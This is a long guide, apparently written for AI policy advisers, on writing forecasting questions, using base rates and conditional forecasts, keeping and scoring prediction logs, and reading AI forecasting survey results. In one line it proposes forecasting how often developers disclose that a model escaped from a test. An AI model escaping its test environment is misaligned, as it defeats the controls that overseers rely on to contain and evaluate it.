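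Identifying the bill by number would not be safe either, because Congress can replace a bill's entire text. H.R. 2347 originally proposed exempting damages over sexual acts or contact from income tax. In the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), senators replaced the whole text with an overhaul of energy and environmental permits. President Trump signed the permitting law on 3 December, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Anyone who forecast "H.R. 2347 will become law" because of its tax provisions would have been right by accident.

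The third claim is "The labs will accept outside scrutiny." Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That suggests a question with a number for an answer:

*Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how many will have publicly named an external safety auditor, hired by 31 December 2026, by 15 January 2027?*

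- Source: the companies' websites, or a statement by the US government.
- What doesn't count: a company's statement that it has hired an auditor without saying which one.
- Odd case: if the White House extends its deadline, the dates in the question stay the same.

This question is easy to settle, but it measures only disclosure. A company could hire an excellent auditor and keep the name private, or publicly name a weak one. The adviser should note this limitation next to the question, because in six months it will be tempting to treat the answer as evidence of how well the company was audited.

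Before finalising the wording, the adviser can ask a colleague to invent an outcome that the rules don't decide. Forecasters can misread even a question that names its data source. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview with two successful participants in the forecasting programme of RAND, an American research organisation, Chris Adams recalls misreading how a question about the Space Force budget defined its measure. He caught the mistake only after reading other people's reasoning.

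### A base rate, worked through

Once the question is clear, the forecaster needs a starting number. Joseph Matveyenko, the other forecaster in the RAND interview, was advised to enter the plain base rate as a first forecast and then update it. An example is the longer-term question of whether the same bill, Trahan's FRONTIER Act, will become law under that name before the next Congress ends in January 2029.

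The obvious comparison class is all bills in a recent Congress. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), members introduced roughly 16,000 bills and 274 became public laws, a base rate of about 1.7%.

Most of those bills never had a serious chance, so the adviser adjusts for how this one differs. The multipliers below are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| Step | Reason | Multiply by | Running estimate |
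|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 274 of about 16,000 | | 1.7% |
| A serious sponsor | Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Democrats take control of Congress in January | 4 | 6.8% |
| Interest in the Senate | The Commerce Committee's senior Democrat wants legislation on frontier AI | 1.5 | 10.2% |
| Rival bills | Congress may choose the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act instead | 1/2 | 5.1% |
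| Little Republican support | A Republican president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto | 2/3 | 3.4% |

The evidence for the Senate step is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), which sets out Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles for legislation and executive action. This evidence partly overlaps with the previous step, since both depend on Democrats gaining power, so the multiplier is small. The adviser can multiply probabilities directly while they are this low, but should multiply the odds when they are higher, because otherwise the answer could exceed 100%.

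Someone else might defend 2% or 8%, but would have trouble defending 40%, the sort of estimate people can reach after reading a week of excited headlines. Writing the steps down also lets the adviser see which multiplier was too low if the bill passes.

The forecast depends heavily on the question's wording. If the question had covered this bill's text under any name, including as part of a larger law, the forecast would have to be higher. If it had covered any law that lets the government block dangerous models, the rival bills would be a reason to raise the forecast instead of halving it.

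A narrower comparison class is sometimes more relevant, but it contains fewer cases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Zero out of 11 doesn't justify a forecast of 0% for the next such bill. One common rule adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which gives 1 out of 13, or about 8%. That figure describes bills that had only a few months to reach the floor, so it would be too low for a bill with two years left. Matveyenko made a related mistake, using only recent months as a base rate until other forecasters objected.

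### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Many of the outcomes that AI advisers care about are ten years away or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how accurate such forecasts had been, and even commissioned a new study of old ones. Muehlhauser learned little from either, for seven reasons:

- Vague wording. A 1964 forecast expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no standard of reliability.
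- Missing data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The study found two sources to check it against, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15.
- No probabilities. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they said 50% and badly overconfident if they said 90%.
- No baseline. Without a simple poll or trend line from the same period, nobody can tell whether the forecasts were difficult.
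- Weak incentives. Many exercises had no plan to check the answers, and few had people competing on the same questions.
- No way to isolate causes. Few studies could show which method or habit had made some forecasts better than others.
- Doubtful relevance. The old exercises involved different kinds of question, and different training, from those of a modern grant-maker.

An adviser can avoid several of these problems when writing a question by giving a probability, naming a second data source in case the first disappears, and recording what a naive method would predict. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the simplest baseline is random guessing. Muehlhauser notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock could compare experts with this baseline because the answer options in his tournaments covered every possibility without overlapping.

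None of this shortens the wait. For that, the adviser needs questions that close sooner.

### Signposts for slow outcomes

A signpost is an early event that would change the forecast of a slow one. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim says he sometimes notes signposts to watch for while reading the news.

Suppose an adviser gives a 40% chance that, by 2030, EU enforcement will have changed how American labs test models internally. The adviser thinks the opening of proceedings against OpenAI by 31 January might be a signpost, and gives it a 60% chance. To check whether the signpost is useful, the adviser estimates what the 2030 forecast would become after each answer. If it would rise to 50% after a yes and fall to 25% after a no, the signpost is informative. These forecasts are also consistent, because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%. If the 2030 forecast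 would stay at 40% either way, the January question may be good practice but wouldn't help the adviser forecast the 2030 outcome.

Writing down those two numbers in advance has another benefit. When January comes, the adviser can't decide afterwards that the news was never important.

### Conditional forecasts for recommendations

Answering "What happens if the government takes our advice?" requires two conditional forecasts of the same event, one if the government takes the advice and one if it doesn't. For example, an adviser who is considering recommending that a government make AI developers report serious incidents could forecast, under each condition, whether at least 20 incident reports will become public between July 2027 and July 2028.

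- If the government adopts mandatory reporting by 1 July 2027, the adviser gives the event a 60% chance.
- If it does not, the adviser gives the event a 25% chance.

The condition in a conditional forecast needs its own date and rules. Governments often adopt a weaker version of what advisers recommend, so the question writer should specify whether a rule that covers only the largest developers meets the condition. If the condition is not met, the adviser marks the forecast void instead of scoring it.

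A third forecast, of the overall chance of 20 public reports, can be scored whatever the government does. If the adviser thinks that adoption has a 30% chance, this forecast should be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 25% = 35.5%. It also helps check the other forecasts, because an adviser whose instinct for the overall chance is 55% has to revise at least one of the numbers.

A government that adopts the rule may differ in other ways from one that doesn't, so the gap between 60% and 25% is not an estimate of the rule's effect.

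### Ranges and groups of questions

Many policy questions concern amounts, and a yes-or-no question leaves out much of the answer. Adams prefers questions about quantities to yes-or-no questions about very rare events. For example, Adams suggests asking how many drones will be registered in the United States instead of whether there will be a drone strike, because the aviation regulator publishes monthly data. Adams also likes rolling questions, which repeat at regular intervals and reveal sudden changes. An AI adviser could forecast each quarter how many times developers will disclose that a model escaped from a test.

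A forecaster can predict a quantity by giving a 90% range, as in a calibration exercise, or by giving the probability that it will exceed each of several thresholds, which works with the Brier score. Suppose the adviser forecasts the number of bills with "artificial intelligence" in their titles that House committees will approve in the first half of 2027, and the answer turns out to be 14.

| Threshold | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
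|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 |
| More than 10 | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| More than 20 | 20% | No | 0.0400 |

The average is 0.074. The probabilities must fall as the thresholds rise, because every count above 20 is also above 10. When a question instead offers separate options, such as "0 to 5" and "6 to 10", the probabilities must add up to 100%. Matveyenko says many RAND participants struggled with five-option questions, unsure whether to treat them as several forecasts.

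No single question captures a large uncertainty such as whether the United States will gain real control over dangerous models. A group of questions can cover more of it:

- Will any House or Senate committee approve a bill that lets the government block a model's release by 30 June 2027?
- Will a Republican cosponsor the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act by 31 March 2027? As of early December, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer.
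- If a committee approves such a bill, will the approved text leave stronger state laws in place?
- Will the text let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, as the SAFE AI Act would?

The last two questions count only if a committee approves such a bill. The answers will tend to be correlated. A scandal that distracts Congress for six months could resolve the first two questions as no and void the last two, so two wrong forecasts might reflect one misjudgment. The adviser should label the four questions as a group in the prediction log and be wary of counting them as separate tests.

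### When the important question won't settle

Muehlhauser reports that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting questions were imprecise, and that many were too imprecise to judge for accuracy. This was partly because staff wrote them quickly while filling in grant documents, and partly because the factors that mattered most to a grant were often impossible, or far too much work, to state precisely.

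AI policy has the same difficulty. "Will the Commission announce proceedings by 31 January?" is easy to settle, but people care about it because they want to know whether the proceedings will make anyone safer. An adviser who keeps only questions that are easy to settle will gradually learn to predict announcements. Signposts and groups of questions narrow the gap between what is easy to score and what matters, but they can't close it, because every easily scored question is a proxy for something harder to score.

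A more direct remedy is to let people grade the outcome later. Muehlhauser calls this the "human judge" approach and thinks it could in principle make almost any imprecise forecast precise, though often at prohibitive cost. For the claim about EU enforcement, the adviser might write: "In January 2030, three people will read the public evidence and vote on whether the AI Act has substantially changed how OpenAI tests models internally. The question resolves as yes if at least two vote yes."

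The forecaster is then predicting the panel's verdict, including the effect of anything the panel overlooks. To make that verdict worth predicting, the adviser should choose the panel and some substitutes in advance, and include somebody who is likely to disagree with the others. The question should give an example of a change that would count as "substantially" and one that would not. The panellists shouldn't see the forecasts before they vote, or they may judge the forecaster instead of what happened. To limit the grading work, an organisation could record twenty such forecasts and pick four at random to grade. Since nobody knows which four will be picked, everyone has a reason to take all twenty seriously.

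Sometimes even a panel isn't worth the effort. Muehlhauser accepts that a forecaster may still write down an imprecise forecast to show what they expect, knowing that nobody may ever be able to score it. This is better than dropping the subject, but the adviser should leave such forecasts out of the average score.

### Questions that flatter the forecaster

Adding near-certain questions is the easiest way to get an impressive score. Suppose an adviser has made ten difficult forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. The adviser then adds thirty questions like "Will the MONITOR Act become law by 31 December 2026?" Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, so the adviser says 1%. If none of the thirty events happens, each of these forecasts scores 0.0001, and the average over all forty falls to 0.063 even though the adviser knows no more about AI policy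 than before.

Calibration is as easy to inflate. Muehlhauser's example is forecasting a 50% chance of heads when tossing a fair coin.

Few people fill their records with easy questions on purpose, but questions about bills that will obviously fail are quick to write and pleasant to get right, so they accumulate. Forecasters can limit the effect by writing down, before they forecast, the probability a well-informed outsider would give. If it is below 5% or above 95%, the question goes into a separate group with its own score. These questions are worth keeping because some of the worst outcomes in AI policy are unlikely, but it takes hundreds of such forecasts to distinguish a true 1% from a true 3%.

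### Phrasing that invites a yes

A clear and difficult question can still bias the forecaster towards one answer. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, officials' probabilities for opposite versions of a question added up to 110% on average. The total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions, so a few badly worded items can't explain the result. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than false.

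Most questions about AI policy take the form "Will this happen?", so an adviser who answers many of them may overestimate the chance of action. The adviser can correct for this by also answering the opposite question, ideally a day later, and averaging the two forecasts. Suppose the adviser gives 65% to "The Commission will announce proceedings against OpenAI by 31 January" and, the next day, 45% to "The Commission will not announce proceedings against OpenAI by 31 January." The second answer implies a 55% chance of an announcement, so the average is 60%.

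Friedman also suggests spreading the probability over several possibilities instead of judging one. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and evidence for that explanation already existed. Friedman thinks that focusing on the nuclear question may have made the error worse. For the Commission, the adviser could divide 100% among four possibilities, with proceedings announced in December, in January, later in 2027, or not by the end of 2027. Having to assign probability to the last two makes it harder to overestimate the first two.

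## Keeping a private prediction log and reading the record

A prediction log is a dated record of probabilities, the reasons for them and the later outcomes. A spreadsheet with one row per question is enough. The entry below is invented, but its outcome is real. It is written as if by an adviser in October 2026, when Euronews was already describing the EU as investigating OpenAI.

| Field | Entry |
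|---|---|
| Question | Will the European Commission announce, on or before 30 November 2026, that it has opened formal proceedings against OpenAI under the AI Act? Source: the Commission's press releases. Requests for information don't count. |
| Date | 19 October 2026 |
| Probability | 30% |
| Reasons | Press reports speak of an investigation, but the Commission has only asked questions. This would be a first case under the act, so there is no direct base rate. |
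| What would change the forecast | Up to 60% if a named official confirms that proceedings are coming. Down as weeks pass without news. |
| Decision it bears on | Whether to write the minister's briefing on EU enforcement now or in January. Start now if the probability is above 50%. |
| Update | 9 November: 16%. No news, and half the time has gone. |
| Outcome | No. Brier score 0.09 for the first forecast, 0.03 for the second. |
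| Note afterwards | A "no" at 30% is no surprise, so there is nothing to learn about the number. Never looked up how long the Commission took over first cases under other laws. Do that next time. |

The decision field connects the log to the adviser's work. In this example, the adviser would have started the briefing at once if the forecast had been above 50%. If no probability would have changed what the adviser did, the question is only forecasting practice.

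### Updating without erasing

Each update goes on a new line, and the old forecast stays. The 16% in the entry is derived from the forecast of 19 October, when the adviser gave a 70% chance of no announcement in six weeks. If an announcement was equally likely in any week, the chance of none in three weeks is the square root of 0.70, or about 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of an announcement in the remaining three. This calculation works only for events that could happen at any time. If the Commission had scheduled its decision for 30 November, three weeks without an announcement would have been no reason to change the forecast.

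Updating on news takes a different calculation. In October the adviser planned to go from 30% to 60% if a named official confirmed that proceedings were coming. That change multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 30:70 to 60:40. If the same confirmation had come on 9 November, the adviser should have multiplied odds of 16:84 by 3.5 to get 56:84, or 40%. Moving to the 60% in the entry would have ignored the three weeks that had already passed.

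The adviser also needs a fixed rule for scoring a forecast that changed. Averaging over time is fairer than scoring only the last forecast, which rewards people who update the day before the answer is known. Here the two forecasts each stood for three weeks, so the score is about 0.06.

### What people misremember

A few days after the question in the entry closed, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. By January the adviser may sincerely remember expecting this all along, although the forecast in the log started at 30% and fell to 16%.

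A dated forecast is not much help without a record of the reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026), an AI forecasting researcher, reviewed forecasts registered in a public survey in December 2024. One was that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times 12) would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion. Cotra first blamed the error on misreading the question as asking about revenue over the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. Cotra then realised that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading had made no difference. A one-line note of that multiplication would have made this clear from the start.

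In this survey, Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. Cotra had the impression that the errors had gone the other way in earlier years, but there were no clear forecasts from those years to check.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good public model for recording a change of mind. The group forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update gives Daniel Kokotajlo's old median date, late 2029, and his new one, mid-2028. It then lists the reasons for the change, such as data from newly tested models, so a reader can later check each one separately.

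### Spreadsheet, app or public platform

A spreadsheet is private, holds every field in the example and will still open in ten years. But it won't prompt the adviser to settle a question eight months later, so each closing date needs a calendar reminder.

Fatebook, a website from the charity Sage, keeps a log of predictions and scores them. According to *Introducing Fatebook*, the user types a prediction and later gets an email reminder to settle it as yes, no or ambiguous. The site calculates Brier scores and draws a calibration chart. It also works in Slack and Discord, and in Google Docs through a browser extension. Colleagues who share a question can hide each other's forecasts until they have made their own. The developer, Adam B, has added a separate track record for each tag, so an adviser can look at "Congress" and "EU" questions separately.

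Fatebook started with yes-or-no questions. In their funding appeal on Manifund, its makers said they were likely to add support for quantities and dates. If a tool lacks that support, the adviser can split a quantity into yes-or-no questions about thresholds.

AI assistants such as Claude can also keep the log, using a connector described in Glama's *Fatebook MCP Server* that lets them create, update and settle entries. The adviser should still check how the assistant settles entries. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra used two AI models to help score ten forecasts halfway through the year, and they disagreed about whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party by then. One rated it likely, though nobody had documented it, and the other rated it unlikely.

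Forecasting tools don't always last. Fatebook's developer has said that other projects now leave little time for it. Its predecessor, PredictionBook, had been running for more than 11 years when its maintainers ran short of developers to keep it up to date. In *Notice of related project* (adam-binks, 2023), they encouraged users to try Fatebook, and archived the code in January 2024. QURI, another maker of forecasting tools, is moving to maintenance mode after about seven years.

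An adviser who uses any such tool should export the log every few months and write each question out in full. One PredictionBook user who moved to Fatebook found that grouped predictions had lost their shared wording. If the shared part was "Event X will happen by", only a date remained. The developer was able to fix this only because both sites were still working.

On public platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, many people answer the same questions and someone other than the forecaster settles them, so the scores are easier to compare and harder to skew. But these platforms rarely include questions as specific as whether a particular committee will accept an adviser's amendment. Some leaderboards also reward forecasting early and often, so a high rank can partly reflect spare time. A sensible compromise is to keep work questions in a private log and answer a few public questions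 each year for comparison.

### What privacy gains and loses

In a private file, an adviser can write that their own recommendation has a 15% chance of getting through the committee. Few would write that on a public profile or in a channel their director reads. A log that omits awkward forecasts will be missing many of the ones that mattered most.

*Fatebook* (2023) keeps predictions private by default, but at its launch the developer and two helpers could access the database. They promised not to look at users' questions, but had not yet encrypted them. According to *Fatebook for Slack*, teammates can see forecasts made in a shared workspace, and users can keep a forecast private by sending it to the app in a direct message. Confidential government work should therefore stay on the employer's own systems.

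Even a private score can distort behaviour. One Fatebook user gives a high probability to finishing a task by the end of the day, then usually finishes it to protect the Brier score. This may reduce procrastination, but the resulting score doesn't measure the user's judgment of the outside world. Forecasts about one's own actions should have a separate score.

Nobody else checks a private log, so its owner can delete an embarrassing entry or settle a doubtful one generously, perhaps without noticing the bias. Public checking changed how Cotra scored one forecast. In January, Cotra forecast that AI probably wouldn't be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra publicly declared that the forecast had clearly failed. Several people objected that AI still couldn't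 explain its research well enough to write the paper. Cotra then called the result ambiguous, while maintaining that the forecast had failed in spirit.

Settling one's own forecasts is a conflict of interest, even for careful people. Lifland was deciding how to settle the questions and score the answers in the survey that Cotra took part in, and therefore stayed anonymous on its leaderboard (Lifland, 2026, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

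Publishing predictions doesn't remove the grader's discretion either. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, keeps a public scorecard of the predictions it has made since 2018. It counts 53% of 59 graded predictions as hits, or 66% with partial credit. The predictions, such as that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, are stated without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 53% is a good result on unlikely predictions or a poor one on likely ones.

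An adviser can get an outside check on the log without publishing anything. The adviser sends a trusted colleague a dated copy each month, and at the end of the year the colleague judges whether ten randomly chosen predictions came true. If the colleague's answers differ from the adviser's, either the predictions were worded too loosely or the adviser scored them too generously.

### How much of the record is luck

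After a year, the simplest way for the adviser to check the results is to calculate the hit rate, the share of forecasts at a given probability that came true. Forecasts below 50% can be grouped with those above it, because a 20% chance of yes is an 80% chance of no.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's hit rate varies by chance. For independent questions, the expected scatter (the standard deviation) is

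scatter = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the stated probability and n is the number of questions. For someone who says 80%:

- after 20 questions, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points
- after 100 questions, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A well-calibrated forecaster's hit rate will fall within two standard deviations of the stated probability about 95% of the time. For predictions made at 80%, anything from 13 to 19 correct out of 20 (65% to 95%) is unremarkable. Over 100 predictions, the normal range narrows to between 72% and 88%.

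Comparing Brier scores takes far more questions. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one adviser always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 80%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Score for saying 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Advantage of saying 70% | −0.05 | +0.15 |

The adviser who says 70% is right about the odds but scores worse on seven questions out of ten. The average advantage is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.01. On any one question, the advantage is either −0.05 or 0.15. These values are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092.

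Over n questions, the spread of the average shrinks to 0.092 / √n. A common standard of evidence is that the advantage, here 0.01, be at least twice that spread. This requires √n to be 2 × 0.092 / 0.01 = 18.4, or roughly 340 questions. Even then, the measured advantage would fall short of that standard about half the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of meeting it, the advisers would need about twice as many questions.

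*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives the general rule behind the 0.01. On average, a wrong probability worsens the score by the square of its distance from the true one, here 0.10². Small errors therefore have little effect on it and are very hard to detect, while large ones show up quickly. The table applies the same arithmetic to other forecasts of events that happen 70% of the time.

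| Stated probability | Average cost per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0025 | about 1,340 |
| 80% | 0.01 | about 340 |
| 90% | 0.04 | about 84 |
| 100% | 0.09 | about 37 |

An adviser who only wants to know whether "80%" is too high can find out sooner from the hit rate than from comparing Brier scores. After 64 questions forecast at 80%, the standard deviation of the hit rate is 5 points, so a hit rate of 70% is two standard deviations below 80%. Showing that 70% would have scored better is harder because the hit rate has to be clearly below 75%, the point above which 80% has the better Brier score.

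Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* found a similar result in simulations that compared a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, with others who make random errors. It used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Over 100 questions, a standard test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

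One reader replied that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, perhaps the difference between them doesn't matter. The post's author answered that being consistently off by about ten percentage points does matter. For an adviser, whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. The briefing on EU enforcement would have waited at either 20% or 30%, but with a threshold of 50%, moving from 45% to 55% would have changed the decision.

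### Related questions count for less

All of these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, but a single event, such as a scandal that distracts Congress, can settle many AI policy questions at once.

A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions in each related group and r is the correlation within a group. Suppose an adviser has 100 settled questions in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of questions is 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33. The scatter at 80% rises from 4 points to 7, and the number of questions needed to tell 70% from 80% rises from 340 to about 1,000, which would take 20 years at 50 settled questions a year.

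The outcomes of Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026 are linked. The forecasts form five pairs, each with an easier task that Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In the video pair, an AI that can make a convincing ten-minute film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one. All ten outcomes also depend partly on how fast AI improves in general.

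By August, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. Cotra did not automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. One reason was that the tasks had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Scores on different questions

The rule against comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions also applies to private logs. Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* roughly estimates that the best forecasters average about 0.30 on questions that resolve more than a year away, the same score people off the street get on questions that resolve in less than a month. This illustrates how the choice of questions can affect a score more than skill does.

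The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports a fairer comparison from ForecastBench, a common benchmark for human and AI forecasters. Superforecasters led with 0.086, and the best AI systems at the time scored 0.103. An adviser whose own log averages 0.09 may simply have answered easier questions.

Timing matters even when the questions are identical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The survey opened on 20 April, and the research group METR published a result for a new Anthropic model on 8 May. Anyone who answered after that could use the result, which gave them an advantage over someone who answered in April.

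An adviser can add a benchmark to a private log by recording a second probability for each question, such as the base rate, a public platform's forecast or a colleague's independent guess. Scoring both sets shows whether the adviser's own forecasts were more accurate than the benchmark. Fatebook's relative Brier score similarly compares a user's accuracy with that of other people who answered the same questions.

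### The yearly AI forecasting surveys

The survey that Cotra took part in is a public example of all these difficulties. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that 421 people answered. The survey had 11 optional questions about the end of 2025: five on AI benchmarks, four on OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers, one on revenue and one on public concern.

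Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with outcomes. Most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
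| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

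The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, much too low on Cybench and revenue, and too high on public concern. Some participants gave 80% ranges. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but on revenue only 58% did. Across all seven questions, about 77% of 906 ranges contained the answer. That is close to the 80% target, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because the ranges cover only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown half as fast, the records of hundreds of people would have changed at once.

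In a small record, one decision about how to settle a question can change the score considerably, as it did with forecasts of OpenAI's danger ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for the rating of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unsettled, while the other two had already settled as yes. The median forecasts on those two had a good average Brier score of 0.14. The organisers later settled the weapons question as yes too, which raised the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

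The rankings are also fragile because they depend on when people answered. On about 20 December 2024, midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Only later participants knew this when they answered. Lifland reports that Kokotajlo, who answered before the announcement, came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 early participants. Cotra also answered early and still came third.

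The top few may not be the best people to listen to. The survey's organiser has since warned that people may be reading too much into the rankings, given how few questions there were. Aldous shows why with a simulated tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

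This happens because the best contestants give nearly identical forecasts, so their scores are nearly identical too. The less accurate contestants' forecasts vary widely, and there are so many of these contestants that a few happen to err in the right direction on most questions. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might guess. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters tend to read the same news and make the same mistakes. But the AI survey had more contestants than the simulation and a tenth as many settled questions.

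The survey is better evidence about groups. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Five benchmarks are too few to show that the two groups are equally accurate, but the result doesn't support either group's claim to have foreseen 2025.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January. It again has optional questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift (how much AI improves what people can do) as a topic. Final results won't be available until the year ends.

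### What a small log can still show

A log of 30 or 40 questions is too short to show which of two good advisers is better, but it can reveal gross overconfidence. Beeminder, a company that makes a goal-tracking app, published a Fatebook calibration chart belonging to one of its people. Predictions he had called 90% likely came true about 55% of the time. If a point like that rests on 20 predictions, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. If it rests on four predictions, of which two came true, a calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about one time in 20. Readers of a calibration chart should therefore check how many predictions lie behind each point.

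The log can also reveal a recurring cause of error. In the 2025 survey, several questions started from figures that were already out of date or incomplete. The revenue question gave a total of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, using OpenAI's sales from August, but Epoch AI puts the true total at about $6.4 billion. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. A forecaster who found "didn't check the starting figure" in the notes on both questions would know to check it next time, whatever their average score. Stale figures don't explain the whole error, though, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year and many participants had expected it to double or triple.

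The adviser should check whether a reason that recurs in bad forecasts is also common in good ones before acting on it. If "relied on one news story" appears in six of ten bad forecasts and twelve of twenty good ones, the rate is 60% in both groups, so it doesn't explain why the bad forecasts failed. The adviser can make this comparison only if they wrote down their reasons for every forecast in advance.

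Finally, an adviser can use a small log to spot topics where they may do no better than the base rate. Suppose that on 15 questions about Congress the adviser averages 0.15, while the base rates written next to them average 0.12. Fifteen questions don't prove that the adviser is worse than the base rate, and anyone who sorts a log into ten topics will find one that looks bad by chance. Even without proof, the adviser can quote the base rate to the minister until their record on Congress improves, and spend the research time on topics where their own forecasts have done better.

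## Scored forecasts inside organisations

Unlike a lone adviser, a team that keeps a shared prediction log must agree on who writes the forecasts, who decides whether they came true, who sees the scores and how people may use them.

### A procedure for a team

Suppose a think tank is deciding whether to spend six months campaigning for a law that would make AI developers report serious incidents. The team could handle its forecasts like this:

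1. The person proposing the campaign writes three to five forecasts, such as a 60% chance that the government will publish a draft law within a year if the campaign goes ahead. A colleague who has read the proposal adds two questions about whatever would sink the campaign if it went wrong. Otherwise the proposer can avoid the awkward ones.
2. The colleague answers every question before seeing the proposer's numbers. If the colleague says 20% where the proposer says 60%, the team has something to discuss straight away, long before any question closes.
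3. The team enters both sets of forecasts in the log before the meeting that decides on the campaign. If the meeting rejects the campaign, the team marks the conditional forecasts void.
4. When a question closes, somebody with no stake in the campaign settles it. The proposer can supply evidence but doesn't make the ruling. Every question that has come due gets an entry, even if the entry is "impossible to tell", so that nobody can leave the embarrassing ones open.
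5. Each person sees their own results, and the director sees the whole team's results at each level of confidence. The team uses them to look for recurring mistakes and to work out how far to trust its own "80%". It doesn't use them to set pay.

At Open Philanthropy, the best-documented case, the person who made a forecast usually settled it too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Open Philanthropy's record

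In early 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI governance work now called Coefficient Giving, began recording probabilities for events that mattered to their grant decisions, according to the organisation's *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains how the system worked and how accurate the forecasts were.

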